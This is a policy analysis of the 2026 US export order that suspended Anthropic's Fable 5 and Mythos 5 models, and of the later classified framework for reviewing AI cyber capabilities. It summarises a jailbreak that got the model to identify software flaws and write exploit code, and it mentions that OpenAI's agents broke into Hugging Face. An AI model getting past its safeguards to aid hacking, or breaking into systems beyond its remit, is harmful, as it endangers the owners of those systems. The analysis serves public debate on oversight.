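Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 pair, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or any "foreign person", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, that term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, even if they live in the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff.

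The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). That data might let it obey a similar order without a worldwide shutdown.

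| Date (2026) | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion | General public |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which partly eased the controls on 26 June. In it, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

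### Two names and no number

Lutnick's first letter named two products and set no measurable limit. Other companies couldn't tell from it whether their models might be restricted next, and Anthropic couldn't tell how much weaker or better guarded a model would have to be to avoid restriction. Entry 4E091 was still on the US control list, but the government wasn't enforcing it.

Lutnick gave only a general reason. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the letter, reports that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what the models could do for such users.

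The "is informed" letter to Anthropic covered every foreign buyer, but such letters are normally much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a wider rule.

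In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other models against it, and whether openly available models had the same ability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They could have found most of these answers in a control list entry, had there been one.

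Because the order had no parameter, outsiders also found it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without receiving an export order, which counts somewhat against the political explanation.

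### The jailbreak and the repair

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence Anthropic had heard as a narrow technique that essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

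Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Export officials know this argument as foreign availability. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of any capability described in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

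David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account, as summarised by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials turned to export law only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

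Anthropic assessed what the jailbreak had produced, while the government was worried about what it might produce, since Fable has the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards. A technique that reveals minor flaws in one program could reveal serious ones in another if it works generally. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A published test of how far the technique generalised would have helped settle the dispute.

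Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), and that such assessments were the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the disagreement was about how strong safeguards needed to be, and the government had published no standard for that.

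Before the order was lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quicker reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing resources for joint research.

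Fable returned to the market with its underlying model no less capable, whereas a missile leaves Category I only if its range or payload falls. The government also eased restrictions on Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards, because it had approved the customers. In practice, officials were judging the combination of model, safeguards and user, which is closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold.

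Anthropic has proposed a scale for such judgements, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A government could use the same scale to specify in advance which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model, though someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

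### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two legal powers. Lutnick may have needed only one, but under either he had to show that export law covered the models and that letting a foreigner use them was an export.

One of the powers comes from section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This power suits a new danger that no list entry covers. But the members of Congress pointed out that another part of the section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies such a technology. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the formal approval from other departments that licence decisions do. He was describing these letters in general, so his statement doesn't settle whether section 4817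 required more.

The other power, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented because the section is tied to particular countries. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in Canada, and that Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. That argument would support better checks on customers more easily than a ban on every Canadian.

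The models must also count as controlled "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition best because anyone who has them can run the model. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any item they were necessary to develop, produce or use.

The hardest step for the government is showing that remote access is an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security has issued opinions that cloud computing is not an export, and these also cover software used over a network. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to such access, which suggests that its members thought existing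 law did not cover it. The bureau's November 2026 rule does regulate remote access, but it came five months after the letter and applies to rented chips, not a model's answers.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, through the doctrine of deemed exports. Under this doctrine, an American company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California is exporting it to the engineer's country. This applies only if there is a "release", meaning that the foreigner actually learns something about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. By that standard, an employee who works directly with the weights probably receives a release, but a customer typing questions probably doesn't.

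The government might answer that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay draws a close comparison with ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because customers might distill it.

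### The government's best case and the Legion lawsuit

Rozenshtein's analysis suggests a stronger argument that the model's answers are themselves the controlled technology. The control list includes some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, so an answer that explains how to build such items could be an export when it reaches a foreign user. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. If Fable's safeguards couldn't reliably block those answers, the government could defend a complete ban as the only sure way to stop them.

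The argument better supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He didn't mention particular answers or say which listed items they would help someone develop. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with hacking, and some of the rest would be exempt as public information. A ban on all use also depends on the safeguards having been inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

Speed is also a practical reason to use a letter. A letter takes effect within hours, while a new list entry takes months, and a hostile state might use the model to help attack hospitals or power grids in the meantime. This supports some kind of emergency power, but it is a weaker argument for an order based on nationality, since the jailbreak worked just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have gone on using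 the jailbroken model.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority because remote access is not a release. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. This second argument is less direct because that protection belongs to the sanctions laws.

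The government withdrew the order a week later, before the court had decided whether access to a model is an export. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that officials still claim the power and might use it again. Kessler told Congress as much in July, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

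Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route, in which officials could identify the technical properties that worry them and then publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items without a permanent list entry. All developers could then see the threshold and challenge it.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA,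 the US cybersecurity agency.

A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical systems.
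4. It releases the model more widely.

The order's review period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as many summaries suggest. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a covered model could reach the public much more than 30 days after the government first receives it.

The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that greatly sped up AI research, unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. The three largest American developers have thresholds for all three capabilities.

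Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That sentence does not limit the government's powers under other laws, as Anthropic discovered ten days later. Kessler was answering a question about developers that declined to come forward when he made his remark about his bureau's tools. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6. Both are probably right about the largest developers, which have the most to lose from a sudden shutdown.

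The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials showed it to a group of companies a few days later, but those present could not scan or photograph it and have essentially relied on memory since (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). It contained no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished and it was still unclear which models it covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

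### Models held back and cryptography paused

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) gives the fullest account of how the government has used its influence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release, "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, possibly including Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so it isn't clear how many had crossed the classified threshold.

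VandeHei also describes a request about research rather than a finished model. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal the research.

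*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic had held back such work since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a rule giving the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

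*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that the agency was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies. The quoted statement doesn't mention the pauses. Several news organisations have reported them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research. The claim about rejected models has less support because it rests on VandeHei's unnamed sources.

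A benchmark of hacking ability might have missed this danger, because breaking into a network and finding a weakness in the mathematics of encryption are different skills. The companies themselves told the government about their progress. The request also concerned a subject of research, so it would apply to a modest model working on cryptography but not to a stronger one working on something else.

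The NSA has mixed interests. It breaks codes, so it could exploit a weakness that nobody else knows about, and a right to the first look would give it time to do so. But in early December it publicly warned companies to move to stronger encryption and issued instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

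### What a hidden threshold gains and loses

Secrecy makes it harder to design around a threshold. Nvidia could design the H20 to score just under the chip limit because the limit was public. A developer that doesn't know the tests or the pass mark can't train a model to score just below the pass mark. Secret test questions are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data, and publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers.

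The protection weakens with use, because each decision reveals something about where the threshold lies. Suppose a developer has its own test, scored from 0 to 100, that closely tracks the classified one. It submits a version that scores 50 and learns that it is not covered, then a version that scores 75 and learns that it is. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after five answers the range is:

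100 ÷ 2⁵ = about 3 points

Real tests are noisier, and a company can't produce versions with exactly the scores it wants. The government can also move the threshold. But the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, which would reveal more than a yes or no. A company that submits several models a year will learn much more than a newcomer that submits one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

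Outsiders can't check whether the threshold restricts harmless models or misses dangerous ones. If a harmless model is restricted, its developer loses weeks of sales and can't show that the test was wrong. Nobody outside the government will know that the test missed a dangerous model until something goes wrong. A classified test can also become too easy, as public cyber tests have, without outside researchers noticing. Outsiders also can't confirm that officials treat two companies alike. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

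The classified threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan. Under California's law, a company can work out before training whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but under the executive order it has to ask. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company officials never briefed must decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. Customers face the same problem, since a hospital or bank abroad that builds its defences on an American model can't estimate the chance of suddenly losing access to it.

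Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government keep the detailed tests classified but publish a screen based on compute or capability. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, without learning how to pass it. This would keep most of the benefit of secrecy, because only the tests need to be hard to anticipate. A compute screen would miss efficient models, so the government would still need the power to call in other models for review. Publishing the number of models reviewed, the length of each delay and the general reason for it would also reveal little about the tests.

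A published process would also need milder remedies. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate models and uses blunt tools when a concern arises. In the Fable case, officials could have required a new classifier within a week, or blocked only cybersecurity requests, while everyone else kept using the model.

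### How long an order can hold an ability back

An export order binds companies under American jurisdiction. It can't recall a model whose developer has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. How much the government gains by holding back a closed model therefore depends on how soon an open one can do the same things.

Two estimates from late 2026 put the lag between open-weight and closed models at three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) looked at hacking ability, so its estimate is more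 relevant to a cyber threshold.

If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months between closed and open models holds, open models should match the hacking ability of Mythos 5, released on 9 June, between about 9 December 2026 and 9 January 2027. They should match GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September, in March or April 2027. Taking the midpoint of six and a half months, the 18-day shutdown lasted about 9 per cent of the lag, and a 30-day review lasts about 15 per cent. A government that held a model back for a year would still be withholding it from Americans and their allies after attackers could download an equivalent.

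These estimates compare models the public can use, so official delays affect them. If a developer finishes a model in January but releases it in February after a review, the measured lag shrinks by a month although no open model has improved. Delays might also lengthen the true lag. Some developers of open models are thought to train on the outputs of closed ones, which they can't do until the closed model is available outside the company. This is the best reason to think an order could slow the spread of a capability as well as postpone a model's release.

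Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Lawfare* that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. The lag of a few months before other developers catch up supports their view that controls can't deny access permanently, but that time can still be useful if defenders get the model first. The executive order provides for this through early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The worldwide shutdown in June undermined that aim, because it also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems.
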